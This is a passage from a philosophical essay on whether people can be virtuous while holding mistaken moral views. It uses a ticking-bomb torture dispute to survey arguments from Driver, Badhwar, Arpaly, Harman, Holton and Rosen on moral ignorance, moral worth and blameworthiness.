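Morton also argues that people of high principle are more prone to some failures. His example is Cato the Younger, the Roman senator who defended the Republic against ambitious generals. Cato persuaded the Senate to refuse rewards for Pompey's troops, blocked attempts to win over the wealthy middle class and denied Julius Caesar a triumph. He considered each threat separately and did not see that his refusals would unite his opponents, which helped to destroy the Republic. If torture is sometimes required, Martin could fail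 in a similar way, by holding to a sound principle in the one case where it does not apply.

Waggoner (2023), in *The Vices of Virtues*, uses psychological research on moral, emotional and perceptual learning to argue that virtue itself can cause gaps in moral understanding. A habit that serves someone well in one setting can lead them to act badly in another. Someone who has learned to recoil from deliberate cruelty may therefore be less able to recognise the rare cases where torture is permissible, if such cases exist. Someone who has spent years protecting the public may be too quick to see a prisoner as a threat. Waggoner concludes that even a virtuous person should sometimes rely on someone else's moral judgement.

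### Does virtue ever require ignorance?

On all these views, it is better to see moral matters correctly. In *Uneasy Virtue*, Driver (2001) goes further and denies that virtue requires correct perception. Her best-known example is modesty, which she thinks involves underestimating oneself. If the best surgeon in a hospital sincerely thinks she is about average, then on Driver's view her modesty depends on that mistake.

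Michael Winter replies that the surgeon is simply misinformed. He proposes that modest people have real accomplishments, know what these are worth and tend not to draw attention to them. A surgeon who knows she is the best and doesn't bring it up would meet all three conditions. His account describes many modest people well, but it may also fit someone who privately feels superior to her colleagues and keeps quiet out of good manners. Driver could say that such a person is only behaving modestly.

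Even if Driver is right about modesty, the surgeon is mistaken about her own abilities, so it does not follow that a good person can be mistaken about right and wrong. Driver's general theory matters more here. Bailey describes it as the view that a trait is a virtue if we can usually expect it to have good consequences. On that view, a false moral belief could be part of a virtue. Martin's refusal to consider torture might be one example, if absolutism is false but people who believe it treat prisoners better. McMahan prefers a world of mistaken absolutists for a similar reason. Even if Ruth's verdict were true, Driver's theory would also let us count it against her if people who hold it tend to become careless about torturing suspects.

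In the Oxford thesis *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, Arridge (2025) defends the traditional link between virtue and moral knowledge, arguing that people's moral intuitions are reliable only to the extent that those people are virtuous. Experiments in many other fields show that experts have more reliable intuitions than non-experts, and Arridge sees no good reason to think morality is an exception. On this account, moral experts are virtuous because they understand morality and can act on that understanding. Arridge concludes that philosophers should rely less on their own intuitions and find out what the morally best people think.

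But expertise comes in degrees, and a reliable judge can still be wrong about a hard case. Arridge's method also requires us to identify good people before we know which moral theory is correct. If we decided who was good by whether they agreed with us about torture, we could not use their agreement as evidence that we were right.

### Wisdom in some areas of life

Neera Badhwar denies that people must have practical wisdom everywhere in order to have it anywhere. In her 1996 paper "The Limited Unity of Virtue", which drmaciver quotes, she divides life into domains and makes three claims:

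- A virtue in one domain does not imply any virtue in another. A woman may be kind to her friends and colleagues without being kind to strangers.
- A virtue in one domain does rule out vice and ignorance in most others. If she is kind and just to her friends, she cannot be vicious towards everyone else, or ignorant of the basic elements of what is good for them.
- Within a domain, each virtue requires the others. If she is kind to her friends, she must also be generous, just and brave in dealing with them.

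In a later essay, *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* (2014), Badhwar considers the rare people who may have all that virtue requires in everyday life. She thinks even they are bound to believe some false theories about government, law or economics, which will sometimes lead them to act contrary to virtue when they vote, teach or serve on a jury. An opinion about what officers may do to a captive is partly a theory about government and law, so Ruth could be mistaken about it and still be one of these people. Robert Adams similarly argues in *A Theory of Virtue* (2006) that virtues can be real even when they are partial and fragile.

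Rosalind Hursthouse, who defends a form of the unity of the virtues, points out that we are surprised to learn that a man who ran into a burning building to save a stranger is also a rapist. She takes this as a sign that we do not think of the virtues as separate traits. But drmaciver replies that this would also surprise us if the virtues were separate and merely tended to go together. If one man can deadlift twice as much as another, we expect him to win at arm wrestling, although the two feats use different muscles.

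Badhwar also notes that Aristotle was more forgiving than the unity argument suggests, since he allows that even a virtuous man may defraud someone or commit adultery under great temptation without losing his virtue. This is of limited help to Ruth, because a man who gives in to temptation may know he is doing wrong, while a person who reaches a mistaken verdict believes it on reflection. Badhwar says that people who do wrong on principle, and no longer see that it is wrong, are typically vicious. But she is thinking of rulers whose bad policies have become a way of life and who avoid potential critics. Ruth has formed an opinion about one imagined case and is still arguing about it with a friend.

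Torture probably does not belong to a domain of its own, though. Bailey points out that domains overlap, so being fair to our friends sometimes requires knowing what other people deserve. An interrogator whose children live in the threatened city could not keep his duties as a father apart from his duties to the captive. Badhwar also argues that being generous only with coloured buttons is too narrow a trait to be a virtue. By similar reasoning, a single mistake about an imagined captive seems too narrow to be a vice. To show that Ruth has a failing in a whole area of life, a critic would have to find it in how she thinks about real prisoners, or about enemies in general.

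### How close torture is to the centre of compassion

Bailey offers another way to judge how much a moral mistake matters. She accepts that perfect virtue would require knowing everything relevant to acting well. But some knowledge is more central to a virtue than other knowledge, and people can deserve to be called "kind" or "just" if they are very reliable but not perfect. Virtues can also be closely related. Kindness, generosity and compassion all depend on understanding how others experience their situation, so it is harder to imagine a kind person without compassion than a just person who tells small lies.

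For Bailey, compassion involves wanting to help and experiencing other people's suffering as bad. Torture deliberately inflicts severe suffering, so some mistakes about it involve a basic failure of compassion. A man who supports torture because he thinks a terrorist's pain doesn't count makes this kind of mistake. He would also fail Badhwar's test, since he is ignorant of something basic about what is good for another person. Ruth knows that the captive's pain is terrible for him and thinks that saving the city justifies it. If she is wrong, she is making a serious mistake about justice, because she misjudges when one person's suffering can be justified for the sake of others. But she can make that mistake while feeling as much compassion for the captive as Martin does. If Martin is the one who is wrong, he can still be compassionate too, so long as the deaths in the city matter to him.

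Philippa Foot and Hursthouse suggest a different limit, that practical wisdom requires only the knowledge anyone can gain in an ordinary life. Hursthouse includes basic first aid, which is easy to learn and may save someone, but nobody has to learn heart surgery to be good. Bailey thinks this limit conflicts with the idea that virtue always succeeds. The limit is still a sensible standard for judging actual people. Nearly everyone learns from ordinary life that severe pain is terrible and that frightened people with power over a prisoner tend to abuse it, but nobody learns from it what to do with a captive who is certainly guilty and certain to tell the truth under torture.

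Aristotle would not have expected skill with the ticking-bomb case to show much about practical wisdom. He thought that the young could become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because wisdom requires experience of particular situations. In his example, someone who knows that chicken is wholesome will do more for people's health than someone who knows that light meats are digestible but not which meats are light. Similarly, a prison officer with no answer to the ticking-bomb case may notice that a prisoner is ill and that the guards have stopped treating him as a person, while a philosopher with the correct answer might notice neither.

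## Caring about the right things while holding the wrong view

Some philosophers think people are good because of what moves them, not because of what they believe about morality. On this view, it hardly matters if a prison officer who notices that a prisoner is ill has no moral theory, or a bad one. Ruth could likewise be mistaken about the captive and be no worse a person, provided that his pain and the lives in the city move her as they should. But the same idea can support a harsher conclusion. If believing that something matters is part of caring about it, then a false moral belief may itself show that a person cares too little.

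### Huck, Himmler and Edwards

Jonathan Bennett began the modern discussion with his 1974 paper "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn". In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a boy from a slave state, is travelling down a river with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows believes that helping a slave escape is stealing, and his conscience tells him that he is wronging Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters he can't do it. He tells them the man on the raft is white and leads them to think it is his father, sick with smallpox, so they stay away. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak and gives up trying to be good.

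Bennett sees this as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, meaning any fellow-feeling, such as pity or reluctance to bring misfortune on someone. He compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who preached that God rightly condemns sinners to endless torment. Bennett thinks all three had bad moral principles. Huck acted on his sympathy instead of his principles. Himmler, in Bennett's view, felt sympathy for his victims but followed his principles anyway, and suffered stomach pains as a result. Edwards seems to have had no sympathy for the damned that could have made him doubt his doctrine.

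In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton argues that Bennett misread Himmler. In the 1943 speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler also said that his men owed decency and loyalty only to people "of our own blood". Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt ordinary sympathy for the people he murdered. Himmler already had the stomach pains in 1928, and he blamed them on his constant efforts at self-control. He was therefore probably more like Bennett's Edwards. But someone else could still fit Bennett's description, by supporting torture, feeling sorry for the victims and continuing to support it.

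### Why Arpaly thinks Huck is good

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck is more than a racist boy who did something good by accident, which is all he would be if he were merely too soft-hearted to see a man in chains. She borrows Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The grocer does the right thing but earns no moral credit, because his reason has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. Arpaly proposes that people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the deeper their concern.

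Huck spends days on the raft with Jim, who shares his language, his superstitions and much of his ignorance. Without reflecting on it, Huck gradually comes to see Jim as a person like himself. He is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim, which was unthinkable for a white boy in his society. When he gets the chance to turn Jim in, he is reluctant largely because he sees Jim as a person. Jim's being a person is also why it would be wrong to return him to slavery, so Huck acts for the right reason without knowing it, and Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge".

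She thinks people like this are common. A student may wave Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* in his friends' faces and preach selfishness, then lose sleep helping them with their work. His friends will usually consider him a good person who is bad at abstract thinking. Other people have admirable liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race approaches.

We don't much admire someone who responds to the right reason if the response is shallow. Arpaly says that the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels had frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he called weakness and easily overcame. She imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, we would not admire him much, because his compassion had an effect only because he was exhausted. Huck's concern for Jim was strong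 enough to overcome his convictions without the help of exhaustion.

We cannot directly observe how deeply people care, so Arpaly suggests looking at what they feel, what they notice and how much it takes to stop them acting. Each of these signs can mislead. For example, a thirsty woman may feel her desire for a drink more intensely than her concern for her friends, even though she cares more about her friends.

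Arpaly admits that Huck would be a better person if his moral convictions were not so appalling. People who mistake their virtues for vices are likely to try to make themselves worse. Some right actions, such as voting for the right candidate, are also very hard for someone who reasons badly about morality. In her view, some people who voted for Hitler were morally average but easily misled. Supporting or opposing torture is usually more like voting than like Huck's decision, because few people who have an opinion about it ever meet a captive, so they have no experience like Huck's days on the raft to correct a bad principle.

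### Two kinds of moral concern

Arpaly's account depends on a distinction between caring about what matters and caring about being moral. Someone who cares about what matters is moved by the things that make acts right or wrong, such as another person's pain. Someone who cares about being moral wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call the first "de re" concern and the second "de dicto" concern. Most decent people have both, and the two usually lead them to do the same thing.

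Someone with false moral beliefs can want to do the right thing without caring about what makes it right. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who thinks that killing is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron does what is right but deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes it wrong to kill her.

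In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly describes a test for telling the two kinds of concern apart. Suppose a clever teacher convinces two good people, Diana and Deirdre, that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it because she cares about being moral, while Deirdre keeps refusing because she cares about what matters, even though she now thinks that makes her immoral. If the teacher had convinced them with a bad argument for torture, Diana would be willing to torture a prisoner and Deirdre would not.

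Philosophers disagree about which kind of concern deserves credit. Julia Markovits, like Arpaly, thinks people deserve credit when they act for the reasons that make an act right. Barbara Herman, following Kant, argues that a moral motive must include an interest in whether the act is right, since otherwise the person does the right thing only by accident. Paulina Sliwa holds that praise requires moral knowledge, which Huck lacks if he believes he is doing wrong.

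It is tempting to say that both kinds of concern earn credit, but Arpaly argues that this is impossible:

1. A motive that earns credit for right acts cannot, on its own and without self-deception, make someone blameworthy for a wrong act.
2. People sometimes do wrong because they want to be moral and honestly believe that the act is right.
3. So if caring about being moral earns credit, an honest belief that an act is right excuses people from blame.
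4. If moral mistakes excuse, they do so in the same way as factual mistakes. Someone who gives a man poison, honestly thinking it is vitamins, is not to blame, but someone who gives him vitamins, thinking they are poison, earns no credit.
5. So if caring about being moral earns credit, someone who does right while believing it is wrong earns none.
6. But if caring about what matters earns credit, Huck earns it although he believes he is doing wrong.
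7. So at most one of the two kinds of concern earns credit.

The fourth step is the easiest to resist, because the conditions for deserving praise might differ from the conditions for escaping blame. But if Arpaly is right, anyone who defends Ruth by saying that she cares about the right things cannot also say that if she tortured someone, her sincere but mistaken belief that it was right would make her blameless. The same reasoning would make a sincere Nazi blameless too.

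### Did Huck think he was doing wrong?

Holton doubts that Twain's own Huck fits the philosophers' description. He calls the condition that Arpaly attributes to Huck "moral blindsight", after blindsight, in which people respond to things they are not aware of seeing. When Twain read the episode aloud on a world tour that began in 1895, he introduced it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience" and added a line in which Huck, paddling off to betray Jim, "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". In another addition, Huck scolds his conscience because it would have kept him awake for a week whichever choice he made. Holton concludes that Huck is confused and has no settled belief that he is doing wrong, and that the affection holding him back already feels moral to him.

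In the published novel, Huck returns to the raft and says he "knowed very well" that he had done wrong. Holton thinks Huck may mean only that his conscience calls it wrong. That reading fits the later additions, but a reader who had only the novel could reasonably conclude that Huck really believes he did wrong.

Holton also discusses a more general objection from Zoë Johnson King, who argues in "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing" that people who have no idea they are performing a certain kind of act can perform it only by accident. On her view, if Huck has no idea he is doing right, he does right by accident and earns no credit. Holton replies with the example of cyclists, who steer briefly in the opposite direction before a turn to avoid skidding. Most have no idea they do this, but it is not an accident, because they learned to do it and do it reliably.

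Arpaly thinks it does not matter whether she has understood Twain correctly, so long as there could be people like the Huck she describes. Her less dramatic example is Ted, who thinks he is probably immoral because he drinks, gambles and doesn't mind that his brother is gay. When a friend is having a crisis, Ted buys her a drink because he knows it will help her relax and talk. He believes buying it is wrong, but he does it for her sake. Someone like Ted seems possible, and if so, a person's concern for others can be better than their moral opinions.

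Holton claims that moral blindsight is rare, not that it is impossible. People like to think well of themselves, so they have an incentive to notice when they act from a good motive. He also thinks that sympathy normally brings our beliefs into line with it, much as seeing something makes us believe it is there. If he is right, people who feel a captive's pain deeply will usually struggle to accept comfortably that officers may torture him. They could still hold that view, but we should expect some sign of the conflict.

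### Harman on belief as a way of caring

Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, accepts Arpaly's view that people are blameworthy for an action to the extent that they do it because they care inadequately about what matters. She adds that believing an act is wrong because it makes someone suffer is one way of caring about that suffering. So if people know about the suffering and still think the act is permissible, their belief may show that they care too little, and they may deserve blame for holding it.

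Harman first proposed this in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), in reply to Gideon Rosen, who argues that moral ignorance usually excuses. People often support Rosen's conclusion by comparing moral mistakes with factual ones. In Harman's example, Anne gives her sick husband poison because she has every reason to believe it is the cure. Harman points out that Anne's not knowing she was poisoning him is enough to explain why we don't blame her, even though she also didn't know she was doing wrong. The case therefore gives us no reason to excuse people who know exactly what they are doing but not that it is wrong.

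In Harman's main example, a member of a Mafia family kills a shop owner who refuses to pay for "protection", and he believes this is right. He thinks everyone has a duty to take care of their own, and that people who disagree have fallen for a sentimental morality of loving everybody. Harman stipulates that he has thought responsibly about morality and is not mistaken about any nonmoral facts. She holds that he is to blame for the killing because he does not care enough about not killing innocent people. He is also to blame for believing that it was right, since anyone who believes that must think the shop owner's life matters little. His blame for the killing does not derive from his blame for the belief, because the killing and the belief both show the same lack of concern.

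Harman makes an exception for moral mistakes that rest on blameless factual ones. Suppose a man has good reason to believe that torture quickly makes captives tell the truth, and concludes that officers may use it to save a city. If he is wrong only because torture does not work, his moral belief does not show that he cares too little about the captive.

Harman thinks Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim and blame for believing that he ought to turn Jim in. Huck's concern is enough to stop him from betraying Jim but not enough to make him believe that Jim should be free. Perhaps Huck only partly cares, or perhaps he has two conflicting attitudes at once, like someone who believes she will be away from the university on Tuesday and also that she will have lunch in its cafeteria that day. If Holton is right that Huck is undecided, there is less of a false belief to blame him for.

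Harman rejects the common view that it is worse to do wrong knowingly. In Harman's example, two men campaign against same-sex marriage. Kurt sincerely believes that homosexuality is wrong. Louis thinks same-sex couples should be able to marry and knows it is wrong to work against them for money, but he does so when a campaign group hires him. They help prevent Mark from marrying his partner. Mark can reasonably resent both men for disregarding what they are doing to him. He can also resent Kurt for thinking his relationship is worth less than a heterosexual one, which Louis does not think. Harman concludes that Kurt is more blameworthy than Louis.

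Kurt's sincerity adds an insult to the harm he does, but it is less clear that he is worse than Louis overall. Louis understands what marriage means to Mark and sells it for a fee, which Mark might find more contemptuous than an honest mistake. An argument that changed Kurt's mind might also make him stop, whereas Louis already accepts that argument and carries on. A prisoner could feel similarly about two interrogators, one who thinks torturing him is right and another who knows it is wrong but wants a promotion.

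Harman thinks people can be blameworthy for false moral beliefs they acquired from their upbringing. This may seem unfair, but she answers that blame often depends on luck. She thinks a drunk driver who kills a child is more blameworthy than one who drives home just as drunk and meets nobody. People whose upbringing left them with a false moral view have had a different kind of bad luck. In her words, they are "unlucky to have been constituted as bad people".

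This conclusion is stronger than Harman's argument supports. In the earlier paper, she called such people "(in some respects) morally bad people", which is more accurate. If Harman is right about belief, Ruth may lack some concern she ought to have. Whether that makes her a bad person depends on the rest of her character and on how much this fault counts. Even Huck does not seem to be a bad boy, though Harman blames him for a proslavery belief.

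Harman holds people responsible for the specific moral beliefs they have formed, so it would not help Ruth to say that her opinion is only theoretical. Harman does not, however, blame people for failing to believe moral truths they have never considered, unless those truths bear on how they behave.

### Can someone care enough and still be wrong?

Jan Willem Wieland (in reply to Harman) and Zoë Johnson King (in "Don't Know, Don't Care?") have argued that people can care adequately about what matters and still be ignorant of a moral truth. Ruth and Martin's disagreement may be an example. Suppose both know how terrible torture would be for the captive and how terrible the deaths in the city would be, and would make the same sacrifices to prevent either. They disagree only about whether the bomber has forfeited his right not to be tortured. If Ruth is wrong about that, caring more about the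 captive might not have helped her see it.

Harman could reply that if Ruth cared enough about the captive's pain, she would see it as a decisive reason against torture. But if concern counts as adequate only when it leads to the correct verdict, everyone who is mistaken cares too little by definition. Telling Ruth that she cares too little would then add nothing to telling her that she is wrong. To learn more about her character, we would need to judge how much she cares without relying on her verdict.

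The Mafia member is different because the lack of concern is part of his view. He thinks his family's income matters more than a stranger's life, and nobody who took that life seriously could agree with him. Harman's argument works equally well against a supporter of torture who thinks a terrorist's pain doesn't count, but it is much weaker against someone like Ruth, who gives that pain great weight.

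Arpaly agrees with Harman that false moral beliefs do not excuse wrong acts, but she doesn't think a cognitive shortcoming makes anyone a worse person. She thinks people can make honest moral mistakes, just as they make honest mistakes in logic and probability. Kant believed masturbation was a grave wrong, probably because he had never heard anybody question it. Arpaly's view is hard to reconcile with her earlier remark that Huck would be a better person with better convictions, unless his actual convictions come from some lack of concern or make him more likely to act badly.

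Harman answers a similar objection by arguing that everyone's experience of life provides a lot of evidence about right and wrong, though she accepts that many people who try to find the truth will fail. Her answer is convincing about killing shopkeepers, since anyone who has been afraid or lost a relative knows enough to see why it is wrong, but it is less convincing about the ticking-bomb case, because ordinary life hardly prepares anyone for that.

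The same act or belief can also show proper concern for some of the things that matter and too little for others. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, argues that we can't use accounts like Arpaly's to judge such cases clearly until we decide which considerations to judge people by. If torture is always wrong because of the suffering it causes, Ruth already cares about what makes it wrong. But if it is always wrong because it turns the victim's will against him, as Sussman suggests, she may never have thought about that, however sorry she feels for the captive.

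Clancy proposes a way to choose the relevant considerations, and accepts that it leads to severe judgements. On his revised account, people are often blameworthy for taking the wrong side on controversial questions such as abortion or the moral status of animals, and many people who seem to mean well are vicious. If torture is a question of the same kind, Ruth or Martin could be blameworthy merely for being on the wrong side. This view is possible, but it makes "vicious" much less alarming, since the word would probably apply to nearly everyone on some subject.

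### Two supporters of torture

Suppose that Nadia and Colin share Ruth's verdict, and that the verdict is wrong. Nadia finds the thought of the captive's pain almost unbearable. She accepts torture only because she believes it would make him reveal the bomb's location in time, and if she learned that it doesn't work, she would be relieved to oppose it. Colin has the same belief, but the captive's pain means nothing to him, and when someone mentions it he waits for the conversation to return to the bomb.

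If Nadia is wrong only because torture does not work, Arpaly and Harman can both judge her kindly. She is responding to things that matter, and Harman's exception covers her if she is not to blame for her factual mistake. Neither could judge Colin kindly, because even if torture did work and his verdict were correct, he would have reached it without giving any weight to the strongest reason against torture.

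Nadia's case is harder if torture would work but is still wrong, since the exception no longer applies. Harman would have reason to split her judgement of Nadia, as she does with Huck, blaming her for her verdict but crediting her for other signs of concern. On Arpaly's account, the verdict could be an honest error that does not make Nadia a worse person. But if she tortured the captive, believing it was right would not excuse her.

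Nadia's anguish alone doesn't show that she cares deeply. Driver, reviewing Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, points out that some people act horribly even though their own behaviour torments them. They respond emotionally to the right reasons, but this doesn't change what they do. Goebbels' passing compassion was almost always like this. If Nadia weeps for captives but supports every proposal to torture them, her tears do little to help them and count little in favour of her character.

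It is also not enough that she would change sides on learning that torture fails. Colin might do so too, as he would stop using a tool that didn't work. To tell them apart, we have to ask what difference the pain makes to their thinking:

- Would they prefer a painless method that was slightly slower or more expensive? Nadia would, and would put up with some inconvenience to avoid torture. Colin has no reason to.
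- How much would torture have to achieve? Nadia would need a great deal to be at stake. Colin might accept it for any useful information, since he sees nothing on the other side to outweigh.
- What would they want to know first? Nadia would ask how sure the officers are that they have the right man, and when they would stop. People tend to notice and ask about what they care about.
- Would they say the same about a captive from their own country or family? If the verdict changes although the evidence and the danger are the same, it probably depends on whose pain it is.
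- What else do they do about it? If Nadia cares about captives, she should also object when guards mistreat them for no purpose.

How people react when a cause disappoints them can reveal why they supported it. Arpaly discusses Hans Miklas, a character in Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, who joins the Nazi party while it is still a fringe group, partly because he wants social justice and hates corruption. When the Nazis come to power, injustice and corruption get worse, and Miklas publicly denounces the regime, knowing that this will destroy him. Arpaly takes this as evidence that he had cared about justice from the start, although frustration and hatred had also drawn him to the party and made him too willing to believe its propaganda. Many supporters of torture may have mixed motives too. If someone who says they support torture to protect the public learns that it produces false leads and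 looks for another justification, protecting the public was probably not their main reason.

We should be careful about judging Colin by his manner. Arpaly notes that people can care about something without feeling it vividly, for example when they are tired, depressed or preoccupied. A surgeon who talks calmly about amputation can still care about her patients. If we learned that Colin insists on strict limits and checks them himself, his flat tone would matter less than Nadia's distress.

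### Two absolutists

People can also share the absolutist verdict for different reasons. Tomas refuses to torture because of what it would do to the captive, while Greta refuses because she doesn't want to be someone who has tortured. If absolutism is true, both hold the correct view and do the right thing.

On Arpaly's account, Tomas deserves credit for refusing and Greta deserves little or none. Arpaly opens her paper with Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who takes up charity after an unhappy love affair and loses interest in it when the next lover arrives. She seems to love the romance of morality more than morality itself. Greta may be similar. Her refusal benefits the captive, but she is thinking mainly about herself.

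Wanting to keep one's hands clean differs from caring about being moral. Someone who wants to do whatever is right will worry about whether refusing is right, especially if people may die because of it. Herman could give that person credit for the refusal. Greta, however, wants to avoid a stain on her record, and she may prefer not to examine too closely whether she is right.

The difference between Tomas and Greta would show if their superior offered to hand the captive to another agency, which would torture him in a distant prison. Greta would not be the one torturing him, so she would have no reason of her own to object. Tomas would, because the captive would suffer just as much. He might protest, alert a lawyer or try to stop the transfer.

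Many absolutists think that nobody may torture one person, even to stop others from torturing five. If Tomas refuses to do so, it doesn't show that he cares only about his own innocence, since he thinks the same rule applies to everyone. We learn more from whether he uses the means he thinks are permissible to protect the people in the city. Someone who cares about what matters can refuse to torture and still search desperately for the bomb or help move people out of danger. If Greta thinks her part is over once she has refused, that suggests she doesn't care enough about the people at risk.

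If absolutism is false and torture is required, Tomas and Greta both have the wrong view. Harman's account would then give us a reason to suspect that both care too little about the people who will die. But Tomas has given too much weight to something that matters, while Greta has let people die to protect her idea of herself. Tomas may have more in common with Nadia than with Greta. He and Nadia disagree about whether officers may torture the captive, but both would want to know who the captive is, whether he is hurt and whether there is another way to find the bomb.

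## Whether the mistake is the person's own fault

Harman blames people for false moral beliefs they absorbed as children, which many philosophers find unfair. They think a mistake counts against someone only if that person could reasonably have avoided it. On their view, we cannot blame Ruth or Martin for a mistaken verdict until we know how they came to hold it and what chances they had to learn better.

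### Mistaken conscience in Abelard and Aquinas

Medieval theologians discussed whether the men who crucified Christ were at fault if they believed they were doing right. Peter Abelard, in the *Ethics* he wrote in the late 1130s, held that people sin by consenting to what they believe is wrong, because this shows contempt for God. Those who killed Christ or the martyrs in the sincere belief that they were serving God showed no such contempt, so strictly speaking they did not sin. Abelard thought they would have sinned more seriously by sparing their victims against their conscience. But he did not think their sincerity made their intention good, because a good intention also required their belief that they were pleasing God to be true. A church council at Sens condemned his claim about the crucifixion soon afterwards.

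More than a century later, in the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas agreed that people do wrong if they act against their conscience, even when it is mistaken, since they choose what they take to be evil. But he thought following a mistaken conscience excuses people only if their ignorance is not their own doing. It is their own doing if they want to stay ignorant or neglect to learn something they ought to know. In his example, a man who sleeps with another woman because he mistakes her for his wife is excused, but a man who does so because he thinks adultery is permissible is not, since everyone is bound to know God's law on the subject.

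The second man therefore seems unable to avoid doing wrong, whether he follows his conscience or not. Aquinas answers that he can give up his error. This advice is easy to follow for someone who suspects he is mistaken, but less useful to someone who doesn't. Modern philosophers disagree about whether we can blame such a person at all.

### An argument that blame is rare

Suppose two officials, Irene and Felix, authorise the torture of suspects on thin evidence, when there is no bomb and no deadline. Ruth and Martin would agree that this is wrong, but Irene and Felix think it is permissible. Irene has a report in her desk in which doctors and former prisoners describe what happens in the interrogation rooms and how little it achieves. She has never opened it and has told her staff not to brief her on it. Felix grew up in a closed garrison town where teachers presented interrogators as heroes,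 and nobody he knew ever questioned this. He has read everything anyone gave him.

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have an argument that would probably excuse Felix and might excuse Irene too. Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, describes both men's versions, and Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017), in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, set out Zimmerman's step by step. Applied to Felix, the argument runs roughly as follows:

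1. Felix does wrong but does not know that it is wrong.
2. People are to blame for a wrong they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
3. Nobody directly controls what they believe, so people are to blame for their ignorance only if it came from some earlier blameworthy failure, such as failing to inquire.
4. If they did not know that this earlier failure was wrong, steps 2 and 3 apply to it as well, and we have to look for a still earlier one.
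5. This cannot go on forever, so blame has to start with something the person did while knowing it was wrong.
6. So Felix is to blame only if his ignorance goes back to a knowing wrong.

Rosen calls this knowing wrongdoing "clear-eyed akrasia", from the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. He accepts that people have duties to inquire, for example to seek advice before launching a war. But he thinks people who neglect these duties usually don't realise it, and that we can seldom confirm that someone knew. He therefore concludes that much of our ordinary blame lacks a basis.

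Felix has probably never done anything of this kind. Irene has, if she knew she ought to read the report and decided not to. But if she told herself that she was too busy, and believed it, Rosen would have to excuse her or look for an earlier time when she knowingly did wrong.

The second step is the easiest to challenge. We blame people for what they do in anger, even if they could not help being angry, so it is not obvious why ignorance should be different. Zimmerman answers that an angry man can still know he ought not to hit anyone, whereas a person who acts in ignorance of a wrong is by definition unaware of it. That is true, but it supports the second step only if blame requires awareness of the wrong, which his critics deny.

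Alvarez and Littlejohn, who are among these critics, point out that people can be to blame for an act without being to blame for every state they are in when they do it, since nobody is to blame for being on Earth. Like Arpaly, they think people are to blame if they know the facts that make an act wrong and do not respond to them. Felix knows that the prisoners are in agony, even if he doesn't know that this makes it wrong to torture them.

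They also describe a woman whose guardian angel tells her that one of the ten things she plans to do that day is forbidden. The angel offers to say which, but she declines and does all ten. She never believes of any particular task that it is wrong, yet she seems to be to blame for doing the forbidden one. Rosen could trace her blame to when she turned down the offer, but only if she knew then that she ought to accept it. Irene is in a similar position, except that nobody has told her plainly that the report would show she was doing wrong.

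### What we could have expected them to know

Michele Moody-Adams argues that much moral ignorance is "affected", meaning that people protect themselves from learning what they already half suspect. Mason gives the example of a newspaper editor who demands a story and doesn't want to hear whether his reporters are hacking phones, though he knows they are. Mason suggests that "bleary-eyed" akrasia may be enough for blame, even if clear-eyed akrasia is rare. This fits Irene well, since people rarely forbid their staff to discuss a report without some idea of what it says. Felix has no suspicions to suppress, so it doesn't fit him.

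William FitzPatrick thinks we can sometimes blame people who have no such suspicions. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who dismisses objections and avoids open discussion out of arrogance and lack of curiosity. FitzPatrick holds Potter responsible for his resulting ignorance because his society gave him plenty of opportunities to learn better and we could reasonably have expected him to take them. By this standard, Irene is to blame even if she sincerely thought she was too busy. Felix is probably not to blame, because he had no such opportunities. Mason objects that if nothing in Potter's own mind told him to inquire, it is unclear what "reasonably expected" adds to the claim that he acted wrongly. She thinks it would be simpler to blame him for being vicious.

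Alexander Guerrero argues that people should take more care over their moral beliefs when more is at stake. For example, if they don't know whether it is permissible to kill something, they should generally not kill it. Mason replies that the principle is ambiguous. Irene knows that torture is a serious matter, so she knows she ought to check, and even Rosen could blame her for not doing so. But if Felix thinks that an enemy's pain is a minor matter, he won't see any reason to be especially careful. The advice is also less helpful in the ticking-bomb case. An officer who is unsure whether torture is permissible cannot be sure of avoiding wrongdoing by doing nothing, since torture might be required.

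We could also excuse both moral and factual ignorance whenever someone has inquired as much as we can reasonably expect. We would then not have to look for something the person did knowing it was wrong, and we could ask more of some people than of others. We can expect Irene to read a report on interrogations, because prisoners suffer if she is wrong, but it would be odd to expect as much of Ruth, who has no prisoners. People who agree on this standard may still disagree about Felix, since some will think that hearing a prisoner scream gives anyone a reason to inquire.

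### Different kinds and amounts of blame

Mason thinks the debate has gone wrong partly because there are two kinds of blame. Ordinary blame is for people who share our basic moral outlook and know, at some level, that they are doing wrong. We resent what they did and expect them to make amends. "Objective" blame is for people who don't grasp that they are doing wrong but whose attitudes are bad. We disapprove of or even despise them, but we don't expect an apology.

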